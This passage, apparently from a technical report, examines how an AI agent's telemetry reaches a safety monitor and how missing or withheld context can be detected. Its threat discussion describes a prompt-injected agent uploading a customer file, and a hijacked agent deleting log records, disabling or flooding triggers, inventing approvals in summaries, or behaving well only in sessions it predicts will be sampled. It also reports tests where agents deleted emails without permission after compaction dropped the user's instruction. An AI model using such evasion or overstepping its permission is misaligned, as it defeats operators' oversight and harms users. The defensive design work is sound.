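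Files that belong to only one session are simpler to delete. Google gives deletion as another reason for using buckets, since operators can delete individual conversations from a bucket but not individual log entries. After a deletion, the log entry that refers to the file remains until the log's retention period (30 days by default) ends. That reference is harmless if the file's name was random, but a content hash would still let someone confirm a guess about the deleted text. Under European law, the hash of somebody's personal details may therefore count as personal data itself.

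Giving each session its own key solves both problems. No two sessions share an item, so the operator can delete a whole session without checking the others. Deleting the session's key as well prevents anyone from testing guesses against the hashes that remain. The call records still link together, because the pointers depend only on the hashes. The store should record what staff deleted and when, or the monitor will mistake the deletion for a lost item or an attempt to hide something.

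### If the store is on the agent's side

OpenTelemetry's hook can be configured to write to a cloud bucket or a local folder. The first example in aabmass's pull request uses a bucket, and the second uses `/tmp/prompts`, a folder on the agent's own machine. The telemetry looks much the same in both cases. But with the local folder, every lookup is a request to the agent's machine, which brings back the risks of making such requests and is impossible behind a one-way link.

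If the link runs both ways, an operator might still choose this arrangement to save bandwidth. The host pushes only the call records, about 13 KB for the 200-call session, and the monitor fetches the few items it needs. Content hashes make this considerably safer than an ordinary request. The monitor received the hash of turn 3 when the user typed it, so an agent that later controls the reply can't substitute an invented message in which the user approves the upload, because its hash would not match.

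The agent's side can still delete the message or refuse to send it. The monitor would then have proof that turn 3 existed but could not read what the user wrote.

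## How a receiver can tell that context is missing

A monitor can tell that a message is missing only if something it did receive refers to that message. If a user asks for an upload in turn 3 and the host sends the monitor neither that message nor any record of it, the session just looks shorter, and the monitor may judge the upload as if the user had never asked for it. The check that reveals a missing item depends on how the item went missing.

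| What happened to the item | Example from the customer-file session | What reveals it |
|---|---|---|
| The link lost it | The receiving computer's buffer was full when the web page arrived | A jump in the numbering, or a heartbeat if it was the last item |
| Software cut it to fit a size limit | Only the first 60 KB of a tool output arrived | A length or hash that the host computed before the cut |
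| Somebody deleted or altered it later | An intruder removed the web page from the host's log | A hash chain or Merkle log, checked against a hash the intruder couldn't change |
| The host never recorded it | The telemetry contains no upload command | Another system's record, or a later item that refers to it |
| It arrived, but the monitor can't read it | The model's reasoning arrived encrypted | A test of whether the monitor can read each item's text |

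A monitor can easily overlook a shortened item because a record with the right number still arrives. If the host cuts the text before hashing it, the hash matches the shortened text. The monitor could then have a record of the upload command that passes every check but lacks the destination address.

### Numbering and heartbeats

The simplest check is for the host to number the records in each session. If record 61 arrives right after record 59, the monitor can immediately detect that record 60 is missing. It should wait a few seconds before reporting the gap, in case record 60 is only late.

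The host has to assign each record's sequence number before anything can drop the record. OpenTelemetry's upload queue, for example, discards new records when it is full. A discarded record leaves a gap in the sequence only if the host numbered it before it entered the queue. The host should also number its sessions, or the monitor could miss the loss of a whole session.

The monitor can't tell from numbering alone that the last record is missing, because no later record follows it. If the upload was the agent's final action and the link lost the upload's record, the session would appear to end when the agent compressed a file. To help the monitor detect such a loss, the host can send heartbeats, short messages at fixed intervals that contain the highest number used so far. It can also send a closing record with the final count when the session ends.

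Heartbeats take up little bandwidth. A 100-byte heartbeat every ten seconds from each of 1,000 hosts adds 0.86 GB a day, about 5% of the fleet's distinct content. If the link loses 1% of messages at random, a monitor shouldn't raise an alarm over one missed heartbeat. Waiting for three misses in a row would still leave about nine false alarms a day across the 1,000 hosts. Waiting for four would leave about one every twelve days and delay a real alarm by only ten more seconds.

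Ma and Tsudik's *A New Approach to Secure Logging* also uses opening and closing entries. The host registers the opening entry with a trusted machine, so an intruder can't delete the whole log and claim it never existed. Without a closing entry, nobody can distinguish a log that ended normally from one an attacker stopped.

### Removing a record from the middle or the end

Numbers and heartbeats detect accidental loss well, but an intruder who can edit the host's log can delete a record and renumber the rest. A hash chain makes this harder by storing a link in each record, which is the hash of the record's own content and the previous record's link. The pointers between call records form such a chain.

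A toy hash shows how the check works. Suppose five records contain the user's message, the web page, a file search, the compression command and the upload, and the numbers 12, 45, 7, 80 and 31 stand for their contents. Each link is the remainder when 10 times the previous link, plus the record's number, is divided by 97. Starting from 0, the first link is 12, the second is 68 (the remainder of 165), and the rest are 8, 63 and 79.

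| Log | Links stored in it | Links a verifier computes | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 12, 68, 8, 63, 79 | The same | Passes |
| Web page removed | 12, 8, 63, 79 | 12, then 30 instead of 8 | Fails at the file search |
| Upload removed | 12, 68, 8, 63 | The same | Passes |
| Web page removed, later links recomputed | 12, 30, 89, 48 | The same | Passes |

The chain exposes the missing web page because the file search's link depends on it. No remaining link depends on the upload, so removing the upload leaves a valid but shorter chain. An intruder who can write to the log can also remove the web page and recompute every later link. A real hash function doesn't prevent this, because anyone can compute it.

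A verifier that already has the final link, 79, can detect all three changes. *aiAuthZ* (2026) describes an authorization system for AI agents that works this way. The system records every decision in a hash chain, and operators can copy the latest hash to storage where nobody can overwrite it. Without an outside copy, a privileged user could rewrite the whole log undetected. Its verifier also reports which kind of break it found: a skipped number, a wrong link to the previous row, or a row whose content doesn't match its hash.

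Secure-logging researchers call the removal of a log's last records "truncation". *Secure Audit Logs to Support Computer Forensics* (Schneier and Kelsey, 1999) presented a method for protecting log entries that a machine wrote before an intruder took it over. According to Ma and Tsudik, the host uses a secret key to compute a code for each entry, then replaces the key with a new one derived from the old one by a one-way function. An intruder who breaks in at entry 150 gets only the current key and can't work backwards to forge the earlier codes.

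But the intruder can still delete entries 140 to 149 undetected, because the remaining links and codes are all valid. Ma and Tsudik consider this attack realistic, since an intruder would want to erase the entries written just before the break-in. They propose keeping a single code for the whole log. After each entry, the host combines the old code with the new entry's code, then erases both. To shorten the log to 139 entries, the intruder would need the combined code from just after entry 139, which the host has erased. *Advanced Cryptographic Techniques for Protecting Log Data*, a thesis, calls detecting truncation one of the major difficulties in designing such schemes.

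A monitor that receives records by push is less exposed to truncation, because an intruder on the host can delete only the records that haven't been sent yet. On the overloaded network link described earlier, the queueing delay reached 44 minutes by the end of the day, so an intruder would have that long to delete a record. The host could reduce the risk by sending each new link in the chain ahead of the queued content. The monitor would then have evidence that the record existed, even if an intruder deleted the text before the host could send it.

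Once attackers control the host, they can write false entries with valid links and codes. Ma and Tsudik state that no security measure can protect those later entries unless a trusted server or trusted hardware keeps updating the keys.

### Signed syslog

Syslog is a common format that computers use to send log messages to a collector. Kelsey, Callas and Clemm (2010), in *Signed Syslog Messages*, added numbering, hashes and signatures to it. The sender transmits its ordinary messages unchanged, and from time to time adds a signature block that covers the recent ones. The block contains:

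- the number of the first message it covers
- the hash of each message, up to 99 of them
- a count of the blocks sent before it
- a number that increases whenever the sender restarts
- a digital signature.

The collector matches the hashes against the messages it has received. If a hash has no matching message, the collector puts it in a queue called "Waiting for Message". If the message never arrives, its number is missing from the verified log. If a whole signature block goes missing, the collector can tell from the next one. Message numbering begins again at 1 after a restart, so the collector uses the restart number to tell the new message 5 from the old one.

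This design suits a one-way link because the collector never has to reply. The sender repeats signature blocks and the certificates needed to verify them. If an operator wants messages typically verified within a minute, Kelsey and colleagues suggest sending a block at least every 30 seconds and resending it up to five times. If the final message and every copy of its signature block are lost, no later block will reveal the loss, so the sender still needs heartbeats or a closing record.

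Size limits are a bigger problem for agents' records. The standard requires senders and collectors to handle messages of up to 2,048 bytes, and warns that truncating a message makes the mechanism useless because the shortened text no longer matches the signed hash. An 8,000-byte tool output would need at least four messages of that size. An operator could send only the call records through signed syslog and transfer the items separately, since each call record contains the item's hash.

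A host also needs to number its messages separately for each collector. If it uses one sequence for messages split between two collectors, neither can tell whether a missing number belongs to a lost message or to one sent to the other collector. The same problem arises when a host deliberately leaves out some items, unless it records each omission.

### Merkle logs and consistency proofs

A hash chain is slow to check when the verifier has only two widely separated links, because the verifier needs every record in between. *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (Crosby and Wallach, 2009) replaces the chain with a growing Merkle tree. The hash at the top of the tree, called the head, changes whenever the log gains an entry. The logger can prove that a newer head covers the same early entries as an older one without resending them.

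The standard Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, in *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, uses such trees for public logs of the certificates that identify websites. One of its examples is a log that grows from four entries to seven:

1. An auditor has the old head, k, which covers entries 1 to 4.
2. The log publishes a new head for all seven entries.
3. As proof, it supplies one more hash, l, which covers entries 5 to 7.
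4. The auditor hashes k and l together. If the result equals the new head, the first four entries haven't changed.

Other combinations need more hashes, but at most log₂ n (rounded up) plus one, where n is the current number of entries. For 200 entries, the limit is nine hashes, or 288 bytes. Crosby and Wallach used 3 KB of data to prove that one event was in a log of 80 million events. A hash chain might need 800 MB for the same proof.

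These savings matter less to a monitor with a side store. If it has all the entries, it can compute the head itself and compare it with the one the host sent. Proofs mainly help someone who holds only the heads, such as an outside auditor. An auditor usually requests a proof when it needs one, but across a one-way link the host would have to push a proof with every new head.

A Merkle log is no better than a chain at protecting its tail. If an intruder removes the last entry before anyone receives a head that covers it, the remaining entries still form a valid tree. A dishonest log can also show different histories to different readers. Laurie and colleagues say this could defeat their auditing methods, so readers have to trust the log until other mechanisms address the problem. For agents, the monitor and an outside auditor could compare the heads they received from the same host. Crosby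 and Wallach stress that tampering goes undetected unless somebody runs the checks.

Several designs apply these methods to AI agents. *Right to History* (2026) records agents' actions in a Merkle log at the operating-system level. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) combines a hash chain with Merkle trees and publishes hashes on a blockchain, so that outsiders can check the log without trusting its operator.

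### Actions that nobody logged

All these methods compare a log with something the host committed to earlier, so they can't show that the host recorded everything. An agent that reads a file and then uploads it without logging the upload can leave the same log as one that only reads the file.

Auditors distinguish occurrence, meaning that the recorded events happened, from completeness, meaning that every event was recorded. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) applies this distinction to claims such as "every external action is logged". It proves, under an explicit model, that an agent's own log can't support such a claim without outside evidence.

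Other recent proposals also acknowledge the limit. *Agent Flight Recorder* lists completeness as a non-goal. *PCM* (2026), a protocol in which agents attach proofs to their messages, does not try to prove that something didn't happen, because the sender chooses which records to disclose.

By contrast, *Mandato* (2026) describes a system that checks agents' actions against signed permissions, and claims that an auditor can verify the log's "completeness and integrity". The auditor can detect the removal of a record that an earlier checkpoint covers, but this doesn't prove that the system recorded every decision or that every action passed through it.

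### Records that the host doesn't write

One remedy is to record the agent's actions at a point that they have to pass through and that the agent doesn't control. An agent can't continue without calling its model, so a gateway between the host and the model can copy every request and response. A second gateway on the network connection can record uploads. The monitor then compares the gateways' records with the host's telemetry. An upload that appears only in the gateway's records is missing from the telemetry, while one that appears only in the telemetry may have failed, or someone may have invented it.

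Sardianos, Pla and colleagues (2026), in *HANSARD*, propose recording at five such points: calls to the model, tool calls, messages between agents, writes to memory, and handing work to another agent. The recorders are ordinary programs with protected keys. Each numbers its own entries, so a missing entry can trigger an alarm when the next one arrives. This covers only the channels that have recorders. In the customer-file case, the agent might start a script that uploads the file an hour later. The upload would involve no new model or tool call, so only the network gateway would record it.

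The operator should list the channels before the agent starts. In *HANSARD*, the operator signs and publishes a list of the channels it records and those it knows it doesn't record. An investigator can then tell whether a missing record was lost or nobody had ever arranged to make it.

The services an agent uses can also supply evidence. *Notarized Agents* (2026) describes a system where the receiving service writes a receipt for each action. If there are no receipts, the agent may have done nothing or may have acted somewhere that issues none. A thief whose server received the customer file would have no reason to issue a receipt, so receipts from legitimate services wouldn't reveal the theft.

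An operator can also compare the telemetry with the model provider's bill. If the provider charged for 200 calls and the monitor has records of 199, one is missing. Token counts can also reveal missing content. If the host omitted a 10,000-token web page that the agent retrieved at call 20, and each of the 180 later calls included that page, the provider would bill for 1.8 million more input tokens than the monitor's copy contains. Retries and differences in token counting would cause smaller discrepancies, so the operator would have to allow a margin. The figures should come directly from the provider, because an attacker on the host could change the host's copy. Bills tend to arrive too late to stop an upload.

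GCSB's advice to watch for sudden changes in the volume of data crossing a diode applies to drops as well as surges. If a host's telemetry falls by half while its model use stays the same, something is probably suppressing records. But volume is too coarse a measure to reveal a single missing item, because one 8 KB message is only about 0.00005% of the fleet's daily distinct content.

### Matching one call's output to the next call's input

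The monitor can find gaps in the records of an ordinary agent loop because the records overlap. Bolin explains that when Codex resends its history, each new prompt begins with an exact copy of the old one. Each tool result also repeats the identifier of its call.

This gives the monitor two checks. First, the prompt at call 181 should contain everything from the prompt and response at call 180. If it contains an earlier item the monitor doesn't have, a record is missing. The monitor may be able to recover the item from the new prompt, as Redpanda's system did with lost turns. Second, each tool result should have a matching tool call. If the host left out the upload command but sent its result, the result's identifier wouldn't match any call the monitor had received.

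The second check also works when the agent sends only its new items, because tool results keep their identifiers. A tool call without a result is weaker evidence of missing context, since the user may have interrupted the tool. Compaction breaks the first check because it replaces the old prompt, so the host needs to report each compaction.

An attacker who controls all the telemetry can make these records consistent, for example by removing both the command and its result. This is much harder if a gateway copies the model traffic, because the model normally needs the real tool results to continue.

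### Encrypted reasoning and compaction

An item can pass all these checks and still be useless to the monitor. For example, OpenAI's interface returns some of the model's reasoning as a readable summary with an encrypted part. The encrypted bytes have a number and a valid hash, so a program that only counts items would treat them as complete.

The receiving software should therefore record both whether each item arrived and whether the monitor could read it. It should do the same for redacted prompts and for items whose key the monitor's side has lost. When reasoning is encrypted, the monitor can read the summary but can't check whether the summary leaves anything out. Asking the host for another copy wouldn't help, since the host can't decrypt the reasoning either.

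Compaction causes less trouble if the monitor's store still holds the original messages. But the monitor can't read Codex's encrypted compaction item, so it can't tell how much of those messages the model still has. At call 180, the monitor could confirm that the user had authorised the upload in turn 3, but it couldn't tell whether the agent was still acting on that message.

### Repairing losses without a request

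Sending every item two or three times protects against loss on a one-way link, but it doubles or triples the bandwidth. Forward error correction needs much less bandwidth. The host computes extra blocks from a group of items, and the receiver can use them to rebuild missing items.

In the simplest method, the host sends one extra block for every ten items of equal size, containing the exclusive-or of all ten. If one item is lost, the receiver takes the exclusive-or of the extra block and the other nine items, which cancels out those nine and leaves the missing one. The receiver can then check the rebuilt item against its hash. If two items in the group are lost, this method can't recover either.

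More elaborate codes, such as Reed–Solomon, can repair as many lost blocks as there are extra blocks. The table compares methods for 200 equal-sized items on a link that loses 1% of blocks at random.

| Method | Extra data | Chance that at least one item stays missing |
|---|---|---|
| Each item once | None | 87% |
| One exclusive-or block for every ten items | 10% | 10% |
| Each item twice | 100% | 2% |
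| Ten extra Reed–Solomon blocks for all 200 items | 5% | About 1 in 90,000 |

The last method is the most reliable and adds the least data of the three that add any, but the receiver may have to wait until the session ends to repair a loss. If the user's message from turn 3 were missing, the monitor might still not have it at call 180. Small groups allow earlier repairs, and repeating an important item immediately is faster still. An operator could combine these methods by repeating users' messages immediately and protecting the rest with a code.

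As with repeated copies, the host should spread each group's blocks over several minutes, so that a short outage affects only a few of them. None of these methods can restore an item that the host never sent or had already cut short.

### When a gap can't be repaired

If an item is still missing, the receiving software should put a marker in its place. Without it, the items on either side would run together in the monitor's prompt, and the prompt would look complete. The marker should include the missing item's number and anything else known about it, such as its type, size, hash and the likely cause of the loss.

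Since Xu's monitors usually guessed when they lacked evidence, the operator shouldn't rely on the monitor to abstain when it sees a marker. The operator can instead use ordinary software that accepts the monitor's alarms but not its clean verdicts when the missing item could change the verdict.

Zhao proposes a similar rule for claims about many actions. One proven violation contradicts the claim, even if other records are missing. To support the claim, an auditor needs evidence that the records cover every action and that each action complied. Otherwise the claim is undecidable, and the auditor names the missing record.

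The paper illustrates this with an invented company whose policy requires a person to approve every external email that has an attachment. For one email, the agent's log doesn't identify any approval, and the approval server's records for that hour were lost when the company moved its storage, so the email stays undecidable. For another, the mail gateway recorded the delivery, but the approval server's log contains no approval. This contradicts the company's claim only because the server's log is complete.

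The operator also has to decide which gaps matter. If a monitor handles 10,000 sessions a day, each with 200 items, and 1% of items are lost and not recovered, about 8,700 sessions would have at least one gap. Withholding a clean verdict from all of them would make the monitor almost useless. Sending each item twice would reduce the number to about 200, and sending it three times would reduce it to about two, few enough for staff to investigate. A missing user message should block a clean verdict on any action that needed the user's permission, while a missing list of source files usually shouldn't. If the monitor can't identify what kind of item is missing, it should treat the gap as one that matters.

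The pattern of gaps can also be evidence of tampering. Faults on the link should affect all kinds of items and many sessions. If one session lacks only the web page and the upload command, somebody may have removed them, and staff should get an alert even if nothing else looks wrong. Attackers might also cause losses that look ordinary. Kelsey and colleagues warn that somebody could flood a collector with messages until it discards real ones before it can verify them. Staff should investigate a sudden rise in losses even when the cause looks technical.

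Some deletions are legitimate. *aiAuthZ* erases the encrypted contents of old records but keeps the rows, marks them as redacted and records the redaction in the chain. The row hashes cover a fingerprint of the content instead of the encrypted text, so the chain stays valid and a verifier can tell an authorised deletion from a gap.

With a two-way connection, the monitor can also respond to an unexplained gap by stopping the agent. In *HANSARD*, the system can hold an action until a person approves it. Sardianos and colleagues set the thresholds for this before deployment but have yet to work out what they should be. Behind a one-way link, the monitor can only alert staff. The host can still check its own part of the process and refuse to run a command until it has placed the command's record in the outgoing queue. While the host's recorder was broken, this would prevent the agent from uploading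 the customer file, but it would also stop legitimate work.

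## Sending part of the context by rules fixed in advance

A monitor can also lack an item because the operator chose not to send it. Sending one copy of everything takes little bandwidth on modern hardware, but some operators have slower links. A common top speed for serial ports like the one Jones and Bowersox chose is 115,200 bits per second. That is about 1 GB a day, enough for one copy of each item from about 600 of the worked example's sessions. Screenshots can fill much faster links. Operators may also withhold customer data so that it can't leak from the monitor's archive.

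To send less by a fixed rule, the sender has to predict what the monitor will need, and the argument for sending everything rested partly on the premise that it can't. That premise is weaker when the sender only has to predict which kinds of items, or which moments in a session, will matter. For example, a host can easily recognise an upload, even though it can't tell beforehand which web page will cause one.

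Whichever of these rules it uses, the host should still number every item and send the monitor a short record of those it withholds, so that the monitor doesn't mistake them for lost items.

### The most recent calls

The simplest rule is to send the last few calls with each action that needs judging. Six calls take 48 KB. For the customer file, those are calls 175 to 180, which are consistent with both histories. The window would have to cover about 177 calls to reach turn 3. An attacker who knows the window's length can also plant an instruction telling the agent to do some ordinary work before uploading, so that the instruction falls outside the window.

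*Lost in Context Compaction* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar rule for shortening an agent's own history. The researchers put a user's instruction, such as not to act without approval, in the first message of long conversations and kept only the five most recent turns. None of the instructions survived, as expected. Of 126 instructions that occurred naturally in coding tasks, 17.5% survived, because some agents had restated them while working. A monitor could not rely on these restatements, since they are only the agent's account of what the user wanted.

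The rule saves bandwidth only if the host applies it to a few risky actions. If the host sent the last six calls with every call, it would send 9.5 MB over the session, nearly six times as much as sending each item once. A receiver that kept all those calls would end up with the whole conversation anyway.

### Some kinds of items in full, others as hashes or excerpts

A host can send the user's messages and the agent's tool calls in full, but only a hash of each tool output. If outputs make up 90% of what each call adds, the host sends about 206 KB for the session, or an eighth of the distinct content, including the fixed prompt and the hashes.

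This rule works for the customer file, because the monitor can check whether any user message asks for the upload. It fails if the user's permission refers to the contractor's contact page, which is a tool output.

Claude Code's classifier receives the same kinds of items, and an example from Anthropic's account of it shows why earlier tool calls matter. If the agent writes a script to a file and later runs it, the classifier judges the script's contents as well as the command that runs it, because the earlier tool call contains the script's text. If the agent had downloaded the script, no tool call would contain the text, and the classifier would have to judge the script by its source. The classifier's default rules cover running code from outside sources.

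Adding the first 500 bytes of every output brings the session to about 306 KB. These excerpts help when no one has tampered with the output, for example by showing an error message at the start of a long log, but an attacker can place the instruction further down the page. If the excerpt is chosen at random, the attacker can't be sure of avoiding it, though 500 bytes from a 40,000-byte page would include a given sentence only about once in 80 tries.

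Settings on the agent's side determine which kinds of items it sends out, and an update can change which kinds those are. Release notes from Anthropic describe a new telemetry event that contains the model's response text. Unless the operator sets a separate switch, this event follows the existing setting for users' prompts, so operators who already record prompts start receiving responses when they upgrade. An update that instead removed context could weaken a monitor without anyone intending it, so operators should check after each upgrade that the expected kinds of items still arrive.

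### Summaries written on the agent's side

The agent's side could also send summaries, such as one of 2,000 tokens after every 20 calls, which would total 80 KB for the session. Agents already write summaries when they compact their history, and researchers have checked what those summaries leave out.

Wang and colleagues asked an agent to suggest emails for deletion and told it "don't act until I tell you to". When the session passed 100,000 tokens, a summary replaced the history, and the agent received a scripted message to carry on that didn't authorise any deletion. In all 100 sessions, the agent deleted nothing before the summary. Afterwards, it deleted emails without permission in 30 sessions, and in 28 of those the summary had left out the instruction.

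In one session, the summary also described the task as deleting promotional and spam emails, although the user had only asked for suggestions. A monitor that received this summary would treat the deletions as the user's orders, even if the agent had not been hijacked.

Short tests can hide the problem. Simon Willison's blog quotes Summer Yue, who had given an agent nearly the same instruction. The instruction worked on her "toy inbox", but her real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, which lost the instruction. In Wang and colleagues' tests on one set of agent sessions, summaries of 10,000-token histories kept about 90% of the instructions, and summaries of longer histories kept fewer. Across their main tests at 100,000 tokens, summaries kept an average of 17%.

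Summarizing repeatedly loses more than summarizing once. In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) gave agents a programming task with three rules against cheating. On average, about one rule was missing after the first summary and about two after the tenth. In real users' sessions, summaries dropped instructions about how to work or what to leave alone about six times as often as descriptions of what to build. Salle and colleagues point out that an agent can recover most of what a summary loses by rereading its own files, but not instructions that existed only in the conversation. A monitor behind a one-way link can't reread the files, so it can't recover what the summary lost.

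All these summaries were meant to help an agent continue its work, so a summary written for a monitor might keep more. But even when Wang and colleagues asked specifically for the user's constraints, summaries of long chats kept fewer than 40% of them. A separate program that extracted the constraints and attached them to the summary kept over 90%. For a monitor, the host can send the user's messages word for word instead of extracting constraints, since users usually type little compared with what tools return. Neither study covers a hijacked agent, which could invent an approval and include it in its summary.

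### Complete sessions chosen at random

An operator can send the monitor some sessions in full and omit the rest. Engineers routinely sample software traces this way. A trace records one request as it passes through the programs that handle it, and each program contributes pieces called spans. OpenTelemetry's *Sampling* uses the term head sampling for deciding as early as possible whether to keep a trace, usually based on its identifier and a chosen percentage. Because every program makes the same decision, the operator gets traces with no missing spans.

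If the company with 10,000 sessions a day sampled 1% of them, it would send 100 sessions, or 164 MB instead of 16.4 GB. The monitor would miss a single theft 99 times out of 100. If an attacker repeated the theft in different sessions, the chance that the sample included at least one would reach 50% after 69 thefts and 95% after 299.

Random sessions are better for measuring how common something is. According to OpenTelemetry, a sample of 1% or less can represent the rest very accurately in high-volume systems. But the estimate is imprecise for rare events. If a perfect monitor found no theft in the 100 sessions, there could still plausibly have been up to about 300 thefts among the 10,000.

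Complete sessions can also show what another rule misses. An operator who normally sends only user messages and tool calls can have the monitor judge each sampled session twice, once with the tool outputs and once without, and count how often the verdict changes.

The agent must not be able to predict which sessions will be chosen. If the host makes the choice by applying a public formula to the session's identifier, an agent that can read the identifier can do the same calculation and behave well in the chosen sessions. Adding a secret key to the calculation would prevent this, provided the agent can't read the key. A safer method is to keep every session and choose after it ends.

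### Deciding after the session

Tail sampling decides whether to keep a trace after all or most of its spans have arrived. Apache SkyWalking's *Trace Tail Sampling Inside the Storage Engine* (2026) explains that whether a request was slow or failed anywhere "can only be answered once every span has arrived". This is the same premise about prediction, with slow or failed requests as the harmful events.

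The sampler has to receive all the data before it can discard any. OpenTelemetry's *Tail Sampling Processor* (2026) describes a program that holds up to 50,000 traces in memory and, by default, waits 30 seconds before deciding whether to keep each one. It can keep traces that contain errors, take too long or match other conditions. An operator who recorded an agent's session as a single trace would have to extend the wait to hours, or the program would decide long before call 180. The program can also drop a trace immediately if it exceeds an optional size limit, which protects its memory but would discard the longest sessions.

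If this program runs on the monitor's side, it saves storage but not bandwidth. If it runs on the agent's side, it saves both and needs no message back across the link, but the upload happens long before the decision.

### Recording locally and collecting after a trigger

Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *The Benefit of Hindsight*, describe a tracing system that records everything but sends very little. They compare it to a car's dashboard camera, which saves the last stretch of footage when it senses a jolt. Their argument is that the causes of faults are hard to predict, while the symptoms are often easy to detect. The system, called Hindsight, works as follows:

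1. Every machine that handles a request writes detailed trace data into its own memory.
2. Each machine also notes the address of the machine before it. Zhang and colleagues call these notes breadcrumbs.
3. When a program notices a symptom, such as an error or an unusually slow response, it fires a trigger that names the request.
4. A central coordinator follows the breadcrumbs and tells each machine involved to keep its part of the trace.
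5. Those machines send their parts to a collector. All machines eventually overwrite data that nobody has asked for.

Zhang and colleagues tested Hindsight on 93 services modelled on Alibaba's systems. They randomly marked 1% of requests as worth capturing and raised the load as high as 14,000 requests per second.

| Method | Marked requests captured whole | Highest network traffic | Loss of peak throughput |
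|---|---|---|---|
| Head sampling at 1% | About 1% | 1.4 MB/s | Very little |
| Tail sampling | About 100% at 1,000 requests per second, 71% at 2,000, 28% at 3,000 | 78 MB/s | 14% |
| Hindsight | 99–100% at every load | 2.6 MB/s | Less than 3.5% |

Tail sampling failed because the collector couldn't keep up, and the machines began dropping spans. At the highest load, tail sampling captured fewer complete marked traces than head sampling did.

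The 99–100% figure applies only to collection. In this test, the software fired the trigger for every marked request, so the test didn't measure how often a real trigger would detect a problem.

A trigger can also collect records other than the one that set it off. In a test of Hindsight on a file storage system, a burst of ten slow requests held up a queue. The trigger fired on a harmless request waiting behind them, but Hindsight captured all ten slow requests because it also collected the requests that had gone before that one. Similarly, a host that detected an upload could send any other recent sessions that had touched the same file.

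Hindsight has only a short time to act because its default 1 GB of memory per machine holds about a minute of data. With 100 MB, a 6.4-second delay before the trigger left fewer than 20% of traces complete. Agents produce far less data. If 1,000 hosts share the company's 10,000 daily sessions, each host records about 16 MB of distinct content a day, so a 1 GB buffer holds about two months of data. The buffer should be on disk, since data in memory is lost if the machine fails.

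### Which messages a one-way link blocks

Hindsight's coordinator sends messages back to the machines in step 4, so it wouldn't work on the monitor's side of a one-way link. The operator can instead put it on the agent's side, where the machines can still exchange messages, and let only the collected traces cross the link. A session that runs on a single host doesn't need a coordinator, because that host can read its own buffer and push it.

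Hindsight also handles overload without a return channel. If there is too much to send, every machine computes the same priority from a request's identifier, so they all drop the same traces instead of each dropping parts of different ones.

With a one-way link, the monitor can't send messages that trigger the sending of more context. VictoriaMetrics (2026), a company that makes monitoring software, has built a prototype that depends on such messages. Each machine keeps full spans on disk and sends a central server 33 bytes about each one, including its timing and whether it failed. The server chooses which traces to keep and sends their identifiers back to the machines. In the company's own benchmark, this reduced traffic by 70% compared with tail sampling.

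VictoriaMetrics warns that the design loses much of its value if the server needs most of a span's content to decide. An AI monitor is close to that case, because 33 bytes about an upload can't show whether the user asked for it. The company also describes a variant in which a machine that can decide alone marks the trace itself. This would work across a one-way link, although the machine would still have to send messages on the agent's side to inform the other machines.

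### A trigger for an agent's actions

A trigger for the customer file can fire whenever the agent sends a file to an outside address, without distinguishing theft from an authorised upload. The host then pushes the whole buffer, which holds about 1.5 MB by call 180, and the monitor judges the upload with full context. Sending that much takes about 12 milliseconds on a 1 Gbit/s link. False triggers only use extra bandwidth, so the operator can let the trigger fire often. If it fires in 2% of sessions, the company sends about 330 MB a day. At 20%, it sends 3.3 GB, a fifth of the full 16.4 GB.

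In auto mode, Claude Code uses fixed rules to decide when to run its classifier. The classifier runs on web fetches and changes outside the project folder, but not on file reads, searches, or edits inside the folder. Such rules can miss dangerous actions. According to Anthropic, users often give Claude Code blanket permission to run shell commands so that it stops asking for approval. If these permissions applied in auto mode, the classifier would never receive the most dangerous commands, so Anthropic suspends those permissions in that mode.

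A rule that sends context only when an action looks like a symptom of harm will miss harmful sessions that contain no such action. For example, if the agent copies customer records into a log and later uploads the log as usual, a trigger that exempts routine uploads won't fire, and the monitor will receive nothing. A rule that sends user messages and tool calls would at least give the monitor the copy command.

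### Trusting the side being watched

A trigger on the agent's side seems to let the side under suspicion decide what to report. How serious this is depends on why the agent does harm. An agent that misunderstands its task, or is too eager to finish it, usually has no reason to interfere with a trigger. A hijacked agent that can run commands on the host might disable the trigger, delete the web page from the buffer before uploading the file, or find a way to upload it that the trigger doesn't cover. It might also set the trigger off so often that the host reaches its sending limit. Hindsight protects other triggers from such flooding. When Zhang and colleagues added a faulty trigger that fired on half of all requests, two rarer triggers still captured nearly everything. But a real alarm from the flooded trigger could still get lost.

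Full push also depends on the agent's side to record events honestly, but blocking a record leaves a gap in the numbering, and the attacker can no longer reach items sent before the attack. With a trigger, the attacker only has to suppress one signal to make the session look like one in which nothing happened.

The operator can reduce this risk by running the trigger and the buffer on a gateway that carries the agent's traffic but where the agent can't run commands. Sending the monitor a hash of each item as it arrives would also let the monitor detect edits made to the buffer before the trigger fired.

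Combining two rules gives the monitor a way to check the trigger. The host always sends the user's messages and tool calls, but holds back the tool outputs until the trigger fires. If an upload command arrives without the outputs that should follow, the monitor can alert staff that the trigger has failed. If the trigger fires in 2% of sessions, the host sends about 2.4 GB a day.

### New items with periodic full copies

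A host that sends each item once can also send a full copy of the conversation from time to time. Video formats work similarly, storing an occasional complete picture and only the changes in between. This rule withholds nothing, and the full copies are meant to limit how long one lost item causes problems.

In the worked example, the full copy at call 20 has 48,000 tokens, the one at call 40 has 88,000, and the last, at call 200, has 408,000. The ten copies total 2.28 million tokens. The host also sends 410,000 tokens of new items, which brings the total to about 2.7 million.

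| When the host sends a full copy | Tokens sent | Longest time a lost item stays missing |
|---|---|---|
| With every call | 41.8 million | 1 call |
| Every 20 calls | 2.7 million | 20 calls |
| Every 50 calls | 1.4 million | 50 calls |
| At calls 25, 50, 100 and 200 | 1.2 million | 100 calls |
| Never | 410,000 | The rest of the session |

With a fixed interval, the total still grows with the square of the session's length. A host that doubles the interval each time avoids this, but in a long session a lost item may stay missing for hundreds of calls.

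Full copies are an inefficient way to protect against random losses alone. Sending one every 20 calls brings the session to 10.8 MB, while sending every item three times takes 4.9 MB. But a full copy also repairs other mistakes, such as when the host has wrongly marked an item as sent, and a monitor can read it without any earlier record.

If the host copies only the agent's current prompt, it should send a full copy just before each compaction, because later copies may not contain turn 3.

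### The customer file under each rule

The table assumes that the web page arrived well before call 175, that the link loses no data, and that the upload is the only risky action in the 200-call session. The permission is in turn 3 of the authorised history, and the web page appears only in the injected history. Delay is the time from the upload command until the monitor has whatever the rule sends.

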